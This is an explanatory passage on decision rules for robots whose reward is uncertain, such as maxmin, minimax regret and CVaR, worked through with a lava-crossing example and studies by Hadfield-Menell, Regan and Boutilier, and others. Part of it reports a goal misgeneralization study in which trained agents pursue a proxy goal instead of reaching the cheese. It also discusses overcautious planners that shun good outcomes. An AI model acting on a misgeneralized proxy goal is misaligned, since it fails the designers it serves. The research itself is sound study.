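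The other two conditions are more realistic, because the robot has no feature that indicates lava. Each cell produces 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain. Alice wants to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass -0.2, and she has forgotten that lava exists. In one condition she fits a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the terrains she knows. In the other she trains a classifier to recognise those terrains and attaches her rewards to its output.

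The robot that planned for the worst sample entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple conditions, and the results with raw numbers were similar. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. With so many cells to classify, the classifier has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. The classifier also distorts the features before the robot can reason about them, so it is harder for the robot to work out what it doesn't know.

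These results show that the approach can keep a robot out of lava that nobody mentioned, but the measure can't detect too much caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The experiment also changes two things at once, because the literal robot neither infers a posterior nor plans for the worst case. Testing a robot that had the same posterior but planned for the average reward would have separated the two effects. If the prior on the lava weight were symmetric around zero, such a robot would treat lava as harmless, so the worst-case planning probably matters a great deal.

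Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Suppose an unforeseen golden cell is worth 50 with 99% probability and -5 otherwise, and the detour around it has a reward of -4. Entering the cell has an expected reward of 49.45, but the robot takes the detour if even one of its sampled rewards gives the cell -5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that solving this problem will require asking the designer follow-up questions.

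### The zero point of a reward

The maxmin rule compares one plan's reward under one candidate with another plan's reward under a different candidate. This comparison makes sense only if the candidates share a zero point, but a reward function's zero point is usually arbitrary.

In the lava crossing example, if we add 100 to every outcome under the reward function of a designer who minds lava, she still prefers the detour by 96. A designer who doesn't mind lava still prefers crossing by 4.

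| Option | If she minds lava | If she doesn't | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, originally | -100 | 0 | -100 |
| Detour, originally | -4 | -4 | -4 |
| Crossing, after adding 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour, after adding 100 | 96 | -4 | -4 |

The maxmin robot took the detour before the change and crosses the lava after it, although the change alters no preference under either reward function. It switches once the added number exceeds 96. An agent that maximises expected reward is unaffected, because the change adds $100p$ to the expected reward of both options. Using a credal set doesn't prevent the switch. With $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10, crossing now has an expected reward of 0 for every $p$, while the detour's lowest expected reward is -3, so the robot crosses.

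Evidence about the designer can't fix the zero point either. In inverse reward design, adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory leaves the likelihood of what Alice wrote unchanged, so the posterior doesn't favour one constant over another. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem avoids the problem by assuming a single utility function for every state of the world. Under that assumption, adding 100 to every option's utility in one state would turn the options into different bets. When the reward function is unknown, each state has its own utility function, and the theorem gives no way to line up their zeros.

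Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and generalized it. If a designer shifts the features so that one of two actions scores zero under every sample, the robot will choose that action unless the other is better under every sample. Adding 100 made crossing score zero under every sample. If the detour scored zero instead, crossing would be worth -96 or 4, and the robot would take the detour. So when the candidates disagree about which action is better, the maxmin robot picks whichever one was set to zero.

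They tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The robot's starting position gets the same value under every sample, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training feature counts.** The robot compares each trajectory with the average behaviour that the written reward produced in training, so it falls back on what it did there.
- **The other trajectories.** From each trajectory's reward, the robot subtracts $c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i^\top \phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, which measures how much reward is available under sample $w_i$. The result is the log probability that a noisily optimal agent with those weights would take that trajectory.

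The training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route like the ones from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The robot's choice in the lava crossing can depend on this reference point. After training without lava, the detour resembles the robot's usual behaviour and crossing doesn't, so the robot takes the detour. But suppose every route in training had crossed exactly one lava cell. As the earlier derivation showed, the robot would learn nothing more about whether its designer minds lava. Crossing would match the training behaviour and score zero under both candidates, so the robot would cross. The reward posterior is the same in both cases, but the robot acts differently because its training behaviour was different. Using that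 behaviour as the reference point may be a sensible default if the designer was content with it, but the posterior doesn't include that assumption.

Subtracting $c_i$ is less dependent on history, because any constant added to a reward function also raises $c_i$ and cancels out. If the lava crossing offers only two routes, the detour's worst score is about -4.02 and crossing's is about -96, with or without 100 added to a reward function. Each score is roughly how far the route falls short of the best one under that sample, so this version approximates minimax regret.

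### Comparing with an expert

An expert's behaviour can also serve as the reference point. In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert and tries to do about as well under a reward function it can't see. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 that the agent match the expert's feature counts. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, if the reward is linear in the features and its weights are bounded, an apprentice that nearly matches these counts earns nearly the same reward as the expert, even if it never finds the true weights. If the expert performs poorly, however, the apprentice will do little better.

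In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the problem into a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the reward. The apprentice tries to maximise its lead over the expert, and the adversary tries to minimise it:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\min_{w}\left[w^\top\mu(\psi) - w^\top\mu_E\right]$$

Here $\psi$ is a random mixture of policies, $\mu(\psi)$ is its expected feature counts, and $\mu_E$ is the expert's. The adversary's weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so somebody has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. (Including both a feature and its negative removes this requirement but roughly doubles the number of features.)

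The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the adversary had to reveal its weights first. The apprentice could then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value can be positive. If the expert scores 3 for speed and 5 for safety, and the apprentice can score 4 and 6, the apprentice is ahead by 1 whatever the weights are.

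To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on all $k$ features. In each round, their algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The apprentice then picks one of these policies at random. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations, the apprentice's value is very likely to be at least the expert's plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The number of rounds needed grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's method. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) extends the game to an agent that is still learning how its environment works. It bounds the apprentice's learning regret by the sum of each player's regret and the error from having finitely many demonstrations.

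These guarantees hold only if the true reward is among those the adversary may choose, as *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states. Within that class, comparing the apprentice with an expert solves the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to the reward function changes both scores by the same amount. But the expert must have dealt with the same situation. If nobody has shown the robot a way past the lava, there are no expert feature counts to compare with. Syed and Schapire also describe a version without an expert, which sets $\mu_E$ to zero, so the arbitrary zero point matters again.

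Huang and colleagues instead assume that the expert's policy is within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best one, keep every reward function consistent with this, and maximise the worst-case reward itself, not the worst-case reward relative to the expert. In their example, there are two possible reward functions and two routes. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under the other. The bottom route earns 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning takes the top route, because the bottom one earns 10 less than the expert under the first reward function. Their method takes the bottom route, because it earns at least 90, while the top route could earn only 70.

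They present the bottom route as the more robust choice, but this depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Adding 30 to both outcomes under the second reward function gives the top route rewards of 100 and 100 under the two functions, and the bottom route 90 and 120. Their robot would then take the top route, while apprenticeship learning would choose the same route as before.

Their method lets the robot work in a different environment from the expert's, provided that both use the same features. They show that an exact solution takes polynomial time, and they give a faster approximate method. In one experiment, the expert's map was a 10 by 10 grid with four terrains, and the robot's was a 50 by 50 grid with a fifth terrain added. The robot avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise preferred the same terrains as the expert.

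In another experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart with an unfamiliar block on each side. When the only demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the left block, the agent stayed away from both blocks. After seeing a second expert move freely towards the right block, it ranged further to the right. Demonstrations can therefore make the agent less cautious about an unfamiliar feature when they provide evidence about it. Without such evidence, the worst case depends on the limits on the weights, which Huang and colleagues set at -1 and 1, and the agent assumes an unseen terrain is as bad as those limits allow.

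### Trading the average against the worst tail

A robot that has a reward posterior can be cautious without ignoring how probable each candidate is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is how well policy $\pi$ does under the reward function $R$, and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst part of the distribution. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it averages the worst 5%. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary expected reward, and lower values give more weight to the bad tail. If the posterior consists of a finite number of samples, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

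For the lava crossing with $p = 0.01$, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of losing 100 and a 4% chance of losing nothing, so its average is -20. At $\lambda = 0.5$, crossing scores -10.5 and the robot takes the detour. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it scores -2.9 and the robot crosses. With $p = 0.03$, the tail average is -60 and the score at $\lambda = 0.9$ is -8.7, so the robot takes the detour again. The robot's choice therefore depends on the prior as well as on $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

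A tail average such as CVaR can be written as a worst case over a set of priors. At $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR equals the lowest expected value over all distributions that raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 20. A robot with $p = 0.01$ that maximises CVaR alone therefore acts like a maxmin robot whose set of priors includes every $p$ from 0 to 0.20. A robot of this kind crosses only if its $p$ is below 0.002, one twentieth of the usual threshold. The programmer still has to choose $p$, and also has to choose a level of caution.

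Brown and colleagues tested their method on a simulated factory where replacing machine parts is expensive, and neglecting them has a low average cost but a long tail of severe costs. A planner that considered only the average never replaced any parts. The most cautious planner always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Planners with intermediate settings had slightly lower expected reward but much better outcomes in the tail.

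Their other test used a grid of white and red cells, where a single demonstration suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. They compared their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and with a later linear programming version of the apprenticeship game. Measured against the demonstrator, their method did better than both alternatives in expected reward and in the tail. But they scored the policies on the same posterior that their method had optimised. The comparison therefore shows that their method found a better trade-off given that posterior, but it doesn't test how the robot would do if the posterior were wrong.

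The same test also shows the zero-point problem in a working planner. Two versions used $\lambda = 0$, the same posterior and the same level of caution. The one that judged policies by their own reward took a short cut through a red cell, while the one that judged them relative to the demonstrator avoided red entirely. Some reward samples penalized white cells nearly as heavily as red ones, so a long white route scored very badly in absolute terms. The demonstrator had also walked on white cells, so much of that penalty cancelled out in the relative version.

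Later work applies the approach to harder problems. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and actions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recorded behaviour to learn a distribution over rewards and the full distribution of returns. It trains policies with a broader family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

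Another way to be cautious is to penalise variance. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared this with per-step worst-case planning on 12 by 12 grids. The worst-case planners used 10 or 100 samples, and the others took the mean of each state's reward and subtracted 1 or 100 times its variance. Subtracting 1 times the variance gave the best combination of high reward and low uncertainty. But while the robot was still unsure of the reward, even this planner chose very safe routes with much lower rewards, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

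Penalising variance doesn't remove the zero-point problem. With $p = 0.03$, crossing the lava originally has a variance of 291 and the detour has none, so the robot takes the detour. Adding 100 under the reward function that penalises lava gives the detour a variance of 291 and crossing a variance of zero, so the robot crosses.

Liampas also let the robot ask questions, as Hadfield-Menell's group had recommended. In simulations that introduced new features in stages, the robot still reached the best possible performance, after about 40 updates of its posterior compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, and real designers would probably be slower and less reliable. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses where to ask. If the apprentice's planned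 action in some state has a good chance of being right and a good chance of being a serious mistake, watching the expert act there is guaranteed to be informative on average. A robot at the lava might benefit more from one such question than from any refinement of the worst case.

### How much does the missing information matter?

In Lazzati and Metelli's work on partial identifiability, the feasible set contains the reward functions consistent with the feedback. If an expert's policy is known to be optimal, the set contains every reward function under which it is optimal. If the policy is only known to be within $t$ of optimal, the set is larger. If someone prefers one trajectory to another, the set contains every reward function that gives the preferred trajectory at least as high a return. With several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets for each piece.

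They then specify what the agent has to do, called the application, and a loss $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ for choosing $x$ when the true reward function is $r$. The agent makes the choice whose largest loss over the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ is smallest. That loss is what they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task:

$$\mathcal{I} = \min_{x}\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r,x)$$

For planning, the loss is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the same reward function, so the rule is minimax regret, and constants added to a reward function cancel. Crossing the lava has a loss of 96 if the designer minds lava and 0 if she doesn't. The detour has a loss of 0 if she minds and 4 if she doesn't. If the robot must commit to one route, it takes the detour, and the uninformativeness is 4. If the designer then says she prefers the detour, her answer rules out the reward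 function under which she doesn't mind lava, and the uninformativeness falls to zero.

The measure depends on the task as well as the feedback. An earlier framework by Joar Skalse and colleagues treats feedback as adequate only if every feasible reward function leads to the same choice. Suppose two reward functions are feasible, and one action is best under the first but falls 0.01 short of the best under the second. The earlier framework treats the feedback as inadequate, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's measure would put the loss at no more than 0.01, because the agent can take that action.

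The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. In a small simulated road with three kinds of objects, after six pieces of feedback, the difference in value between two policies could still be anything from -0.62 to 1.02 across the feasible reward functions. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward function could have led to an error of up to 1.64. The guarantee is valid but weak, since the feedback didn't establish which policy was better.

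Lazzati and Metelli say they use the worst case because they assume no distribution over rewards. They do assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the feedback gives no information about lava, the feasible set includes every value in that range for lava's reward, so the worst case depends on the limits they chose.

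## Does minimising the largest regret avoid the problems of the worst case?

Minimax regret judges a plan by how far it falls short of the best plan under the same reward function. Savage suggested this rule but did not endorse it. Regan and Boutilier (2012) applied it in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to agents that know only part of their reward function.

### Regret under rival reward functions

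Regan and Boutilier start from a feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, which may come from a designer's rough limits, her answers to questions or her observed behaviour. They describe a policy by a list $f$ of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, so its value under a reward function $r$ is $r \cdot f$. They then define minimax regret in three steps:

$$R(f,r) = \max_{g}\,(r\cdot g - r\cdot f), \qquad MR(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(f,r), \qquad MMR = \min_{f} MR(f).$$

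The first is the decision regret of $f$ under one reward function, where $g$ ranges over all policies. The second is the largest regret $f$ could have, and the third is the smallest the agent can make this largest regret by choosing $f$. Minimising the largest regret is a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward function that gives that policy the most regret. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 4, no other policy can beat it by more than 4, whichever feasible reward function is true.

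| Route | Regret if she minds lava | Regret if she doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Detour | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that must commit to one route takes the detour, as before. If it may randomise and crosses with probability $q$, its expected regret is $96q$ if she minds and $4(1-q)$ if she doesn't. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 0.04$, where both are 3.84. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that minimax regret requires random policies in general, because they hedge between possibilities. Randomising here lowers the largest expected regret by only 0.16, and a designer who minds lava now has a robot that drives into it 4% of the time, so she might reasonably prefer to forbid it.

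Minimising the largest regret is less cautious than maxmin. If the detour meant losing 60 instead of 4, a maxmin robot would still take it, because crossing could lose 100. A regret-minimising robot that must commit would cross, because crossing has a regret of at most 40 and the detour could have a regret of 60. The rule also deals better with good surprises. The maxmin robot avoided the golden cell, worth either 50 or -5, because going round it lost only 4. A regret-minimising robot would enter the cell, because entering has a regret of at most 1 and avoiding it could have a regret of 54.

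However, counting missed opportunities can also make the robot less cautious. Suppose the programmer has no idea what the designer thinks of lava and allows any reward from -100 to 100. The detour's largest regret is now 104, in the case where she loves lava, while crossing's is still 96, so the robot crosses. If the programmer had set the upper limit at 50, the detour's largest regret would have been 54 and the robot would have taken the detour. A maxmin robot needs only a lower limit on the lava's reward, but a regret-minimising robot also needs an upper limit, and training without lava provides no evidence for either.

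The rule extends to credal sets if the robot picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. If $p$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, the largest expected regret is 9.6 for crossing and 3.96 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If $p$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.03, the figure for crossing falls to 2.88, so the robot crosses. Maxmin leads to the same two choices. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) sets out axioms that the economist Jörg Stoye proved characterise this version of the rule.

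### Zero points cancel, but scales do not

Adding a constant to one reward function made the maxmin robot switch routes. The same change leaves every regret unchanged, so a robot that minimises its largest regret needs no reference point such as its training behaviour.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number also leaves the designer's preferences unchanged, including her preferences between gambles, but it changes regret. If we divide the reward function of the designer who minds by 1,000, crossing gives her -0.1 and the detour gives her -0.004. The largest regret of crossing falls from 96 to 0.096, while the detour's remains at 4 because of the designer who doesn't mind. The robot now crosses, as it would if we divided by any number above 24.

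The other rules also depend on scale. After the division, a robot using maxmin compares -0.1 with -4 and crosses, and one that maximises expected reward crosses unless $p$ is above about 0.98. Every rule that weighs one candidate reward function against another needs a common scale for them. Minimax regret still needs this scale, although it doesn't depend on where each function's zero point is set.

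One could fix the scale by holding constant something that both kinds of designer presumably value equally. The lava-crossing example does this implicitly, since the detour lowers the reward by 4 under both reward functions. That is sensible if the 4 stands for lost time and both designers are in an equal hurry, but nothing the robot has observed shows that they are. Another convention rescales each reward function so that its best and worst routes differ by 1. Crossing and the detour then both have a largest regret of 1, and a robot that may randomise chooses between them with equal probability. This convention treats a disaster for one designer as equal to a short delay for the other, so it discards the main reason for avoiding the lava.

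### Computing the policy

Regan and Boutilier argue that planning one step at a time, as a maxmin robot can, would make the adversary too powerful by letting it change the reward function at every step. They therefore require the adversary to use one reward function for the whole run. The planner must then consider every pair of a feasible reward function and a rival policy, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

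Their algorithm keeps a short list of these pairs and alternates between two problems. The first is to find the best policy against the pairs on the list. The second is to search the whole feasible set for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than the regret computed in the first problem, the algorithm adds the pair to the list and repeats. Otherwise it stops.

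In the lava crossing, suppose the list starts with only the designer who doesn't mind. The robot plans to cross and expects no regret. The search then finds the designer who minds, whose regret would be 96, and adds her to the list. The robot now crosses with probability 0.04, which gives a predicted regret of 3.84. No designer in the full set gives a larger regret, so the algorithm stops.

The search takes the most computation because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. Letting these variables take fractional values is much faster, and in tests on random problems it changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10% on average. But the faster version can underestimate the true value, so it loses the guarantee that makes the rule attractive.

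The exact calculation is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Oh and Kim (2012) cite a proof of this by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. They speed up the calculation by listing the policies that are best under at least one feasible reward function, because the adversary never needs to compare the agent with any other policy. These policies divide the feasible set into regions, and the algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours. On random problems with 64 states, five actions and four unknown reward parameters, an approximate version came within 5% of the right answer in 26 seconds on average, compared with 243 seconds for an earlier method. The number of policies to list can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

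Rigter and colleagues prove that planning step by step is exact if the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in other states. When it is not independent, they let the adversary change the rewards only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives a less pessimistic policy but takes longer to compute. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same definition of regret to a finite set of models that may differ in dynamics as well as rewards.

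### Using regret to choose questions

Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to decide what to ask the user. They ask yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?" One can rephrase each question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so that people don't have to think in numbers. They set $b$ halfway between the current limits on the reward, so either answer halves the range.

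Suppose the lava's reward could be anything from -100 to 0, and the robot asks the designer whether it is at least -50. If she says no, the detour is certainly better, so the largest regret drops to zero and the robot doesn't need to know how far below -50 the reward is. If she says yes, the robot has to ask about -25 and so on, and it needs five yeses to prove that crossing is better.

They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other, called the current solution strategy, multiplies each range by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's policy uses that reward, and picks the largest product. A robot that plans to take the detour never enters the lava cell, so its own policy would give it no reason to ask about lava. But the adversary's policy crosses the lava, so the robot may still ask about it.

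In 20 random problems with ten states and five actions each, the agent didn't know the user's 50 rewards. A regret-minimising agent that chose its questions with the current solution strategy found a policy it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length, so most of what the agent didn't know about the reward function had no bearing on what it should do. Always asking about the widest range left only 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

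Regan and Boutilier also tested agents that planned by maxmin. Except at the very start, the regret-minimising agent with the current solution strategy outperformed them even on worst-case reward, which is what maxmin maximises. Its questions were more useful, so its worst case improved faster. In a larger test, with 900 combinations of state and action, an agent had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-minimising agent asked about only 12% of the combinations, while a maxmin agent using the same question strategy asked about 68%.

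These results are a better argument for minimax regret than the lava example, where maxmin also takes the detour. But they depend on a simulated user who always answers correctly and whose true rewards lie within the initial limits. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work. A wrong answer could exclude the true reward function from the feasible set, and then the bound on regret would no longer hold.

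### Options the robot rejects

Minimax regret has a flaw that maxmin doesn't have. Suppose the robot could also stop in the middle of the lava to collect a rock, for a reward of 100 if the designer doesn't mind lava and -300 if she does.

| Route | Reward if she minds | Reward if she doesn't | Regret if she minds | Regret if she doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the rock | -300 | 100 | 296 | 0 | 296 |
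| Cross | -100 | 0 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Detour | -4 | -4 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

A robot that must commit to one route now crosses the lava without collecting the rock, though it would have taken the detour if the rock had not been there. The rock raises the regret of both other routes by 100 in the case where the designer doesn't mind, which pushes the detour's largest regret above crossing's. Minimising the largest regret therefore lacks the property decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maxmin has it, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, because adding or removing options never changes how it ranks the rest. Here the worst rewards of crossing and the detour are still -100 and -4.

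*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. Crossing and the detour are each best under one reward function, so a suitable addition could lead to either being chosen. The paper also shows that any rule based on regrets has this flaw unless it reduces to maximising expected value under some fixed probabilities.

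*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option can't change a minimax-regret preference if that option is worse than an existing one whatever happens. The rock has an effect because it would be the best choice for a designer who doesn't mind lava.

It is hard to see why the rock should affect the choice between crossing and taking the detour, since the robot misses it either way. That is a difficulty for a defender who says the rock is relevant because regret is about missed opportunities. A robot's list of options comes from its model of the world, so two programmers might agree on every reward and still build robots that take different routes if only one of them thought of collecting rocks.

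### Training against the largest regret

Minimax regret can also guide training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it to counter goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn the proxy goal of going to the corner instead of the true goal of reaching the cheese.

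They call a maze, or "level", distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly could do badly by the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Their first theorem covers training that maximises average return, with returns between 0 and 1, and stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that still pursues the proxy. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 may never correct it.

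The second theorem shows that a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in training. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return on every level.

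To test this, they built three grid environments. In Cheese in the Corner, distinguishing levels put the cheese outside the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is reaching the dish, and distinguishing levels put the dish and the cheese in different places. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Training levels mostly have three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

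The standard method, domain randomisation, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. In the regret-based methods, an adversary stores the levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. One of these methods only reuses levels it has drawn, and a more advanced one also makes edited copies of them. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

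In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomisation produced agents that pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. With all the regret-based methods, agents went for the cheese at 1%, and with some they did so at lower shares. Domain randomisation also needed about 10% in Keys and Chests, but only 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Longer training did not fully compensate in Cheese on a Dish, where 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation at low values of $\alpha$ still gave less protection than most regret-based methods gave within 200 million.

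The theorem assumes that the adversary can find the level with the highest regret, but real adversaries have to estimate regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried one estimate based on the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level, and another based on the true best return, which they could calculate in their small mazes. With the true best return, the more advanced adversary worked in every environment at every positive $\alpha$ they tested. With the agent's best return, it did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests, because agents rarely achieved a high return there and the adversary therefore underestimated their regret. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only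 if the adversary's edits could create them.

They also trained agents by maxmin, using an adversary that selected levels with the lowest return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents learned almost nothing and failed even on ordinary levels. An impossible maze has the lowest possible return but no regret, because no policy could do better. An adversary that selects levels for high regret therefore does not favour such mazes.

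All these experiments use the true reward during training. When the adversary produces a maze with the cheese away from the corner, the program still rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese. The method therefore helps with unusual situations but not with an unknown reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this by listing a reliable reward signal among their assumptions. If Alice forgets about lava and her simulator gives it a reward of 0, crossing it has no regret and the detour has a regret of 4. Training against an adversary that selects for high regret would then teach the robot to cross.

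If the levels instead contained designers of both kinds, and the robot couldn't tell which one it was working for, no policy would suit both. The best any policy could do would be to keep its largest regret to 3.84, whereas the theorem for visible levels relies on that minimum being zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents with hidden information, but the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that the agent can't avoid in the worst mixture of levels and could avoid in the one it actually meets. For a robot whose designer minds lava, that amount is the full 3.84.

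## Can an agent that starts from a set of priors still learn?

An agent could stop planning for the worst case if it learned enough about what its designer wants. Updating each prior in a credal set by Bayes' rule narrows some sets quickly and others not at all.

### Why complete ignorance lasts

Suppose the robot starts with a vacuous belief, which gives every probability from 0 to 1 to the designer minding lava. It then makes several independent observations, each three times as probable if she doesn't mind lava as if she does. She might, for example, keep leaving a hot stove unfenced. After $n$ observations, a member of the set that started at $p$ has moved to $q$, where

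$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{3^n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

After 20 observations the odds have fallen by a factor of about 3.5 billion, so a member that started at 0.5 now assigns almost all its probability to lava being harmless. But for any final probability $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, we can solve the equation for a starting value $p$ that leads to it. For example, a member that ends at 0.5 must start with odds of about 3.5 billion to one that she minds, and the vacuous set includes that member. Members at exactly 0 and 1 don't move. So the set still covers every probability from 0 to 1.

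Only evidence that is impossible under one of the two reward functions could help. Without it, the lower expectation of crossing stays at -100, and a maxmin robot keeps taking the detour.

If the set stops short of 1, enough of these three-to-one observations will bring every member below the threshold of 0.04, and the robot will cross. The table shows how many it needs.

| Highest $p$ in the set | Observations needed |
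|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 10 |
| 0.999999 | 16 |

Each extra nine adds about two observations, so two programmers who disagree about whether to end the set at 0.99 or 0.999 will soon have robots that behave alike. If the evidence is weaker, favouring "harmless" by only 1.1 to one, the numbers rise to 82 and 106, but the robots still end up agreeing. If there is no evidence, as in training without lava, the sets never shrink, and the robots' behaviour continues to depend on where the programmers ended them.

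### Near-ignorance and the imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley looked for prior beliefs that are almost completely ignorant but still let an agent learn. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, give two principles that they and Walley think ignorance should satisfy. Under the symmetry principle, an ignorant agent treats all possible outcomes alike. Under the embedding principle, the probability of an event doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the alternatives. A uniform prior violates the embedding principle. It gives "minds lava" a probability of 1/2 if the only alternative is "doesn't mind lava", but 1/3 if that alternative is split into "is indifferent to lava" and "likes lava".

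Walley proved that only the vacuous belief satisfies both principles, and an agent with the vacuous belief can't learn. His solution, near-ignorance, is a set of priors that is vacuous about some quantities but not about others. Suppose the robot meets many designers, and let $\theta$ be the share who mind lava. The robot can be completely ignorant about whether the next designer minds lava while holding some opinions about $\theta$.

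The best-known example is the imprecise Dirichlet model. With two possible outcomes, it uses beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown share. Each has a mean $t$ and a strength $s$, which acts like a number of designers the robot has already met. The model fixes $s$ and includes every $t$ between 0 and 1. If the robot then meets $n$ designers and $m$ of them mind lava, a prior with mean $t$ gives the next designer a probability of $(m + st)/(n+s)$ of minding. The set therefore gives the interval

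$$\left[\frac{m}{n+s},\; \frac{m+s}{n+s}\right].$$

Before any observations, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Its width is $s/(n+s)$, so it halves after $s$ designers.

Suppose the robot has met 50 designers and none of them minds lava. With $s = 1$, the highest probability that the next one minds is 1/51, or about 0.02, and a maxmin robot crosses. With $s = 2$ the probability is 0.038 and the robot still crosses, but with $s = 3$ it is 0.057 and the robot takes the detour. The robot needs to meet more than $24s$ designers who don't mind before it crosses for the next one. Somebody has to choose $s$, but the choice matters less as the robot meets more designers.

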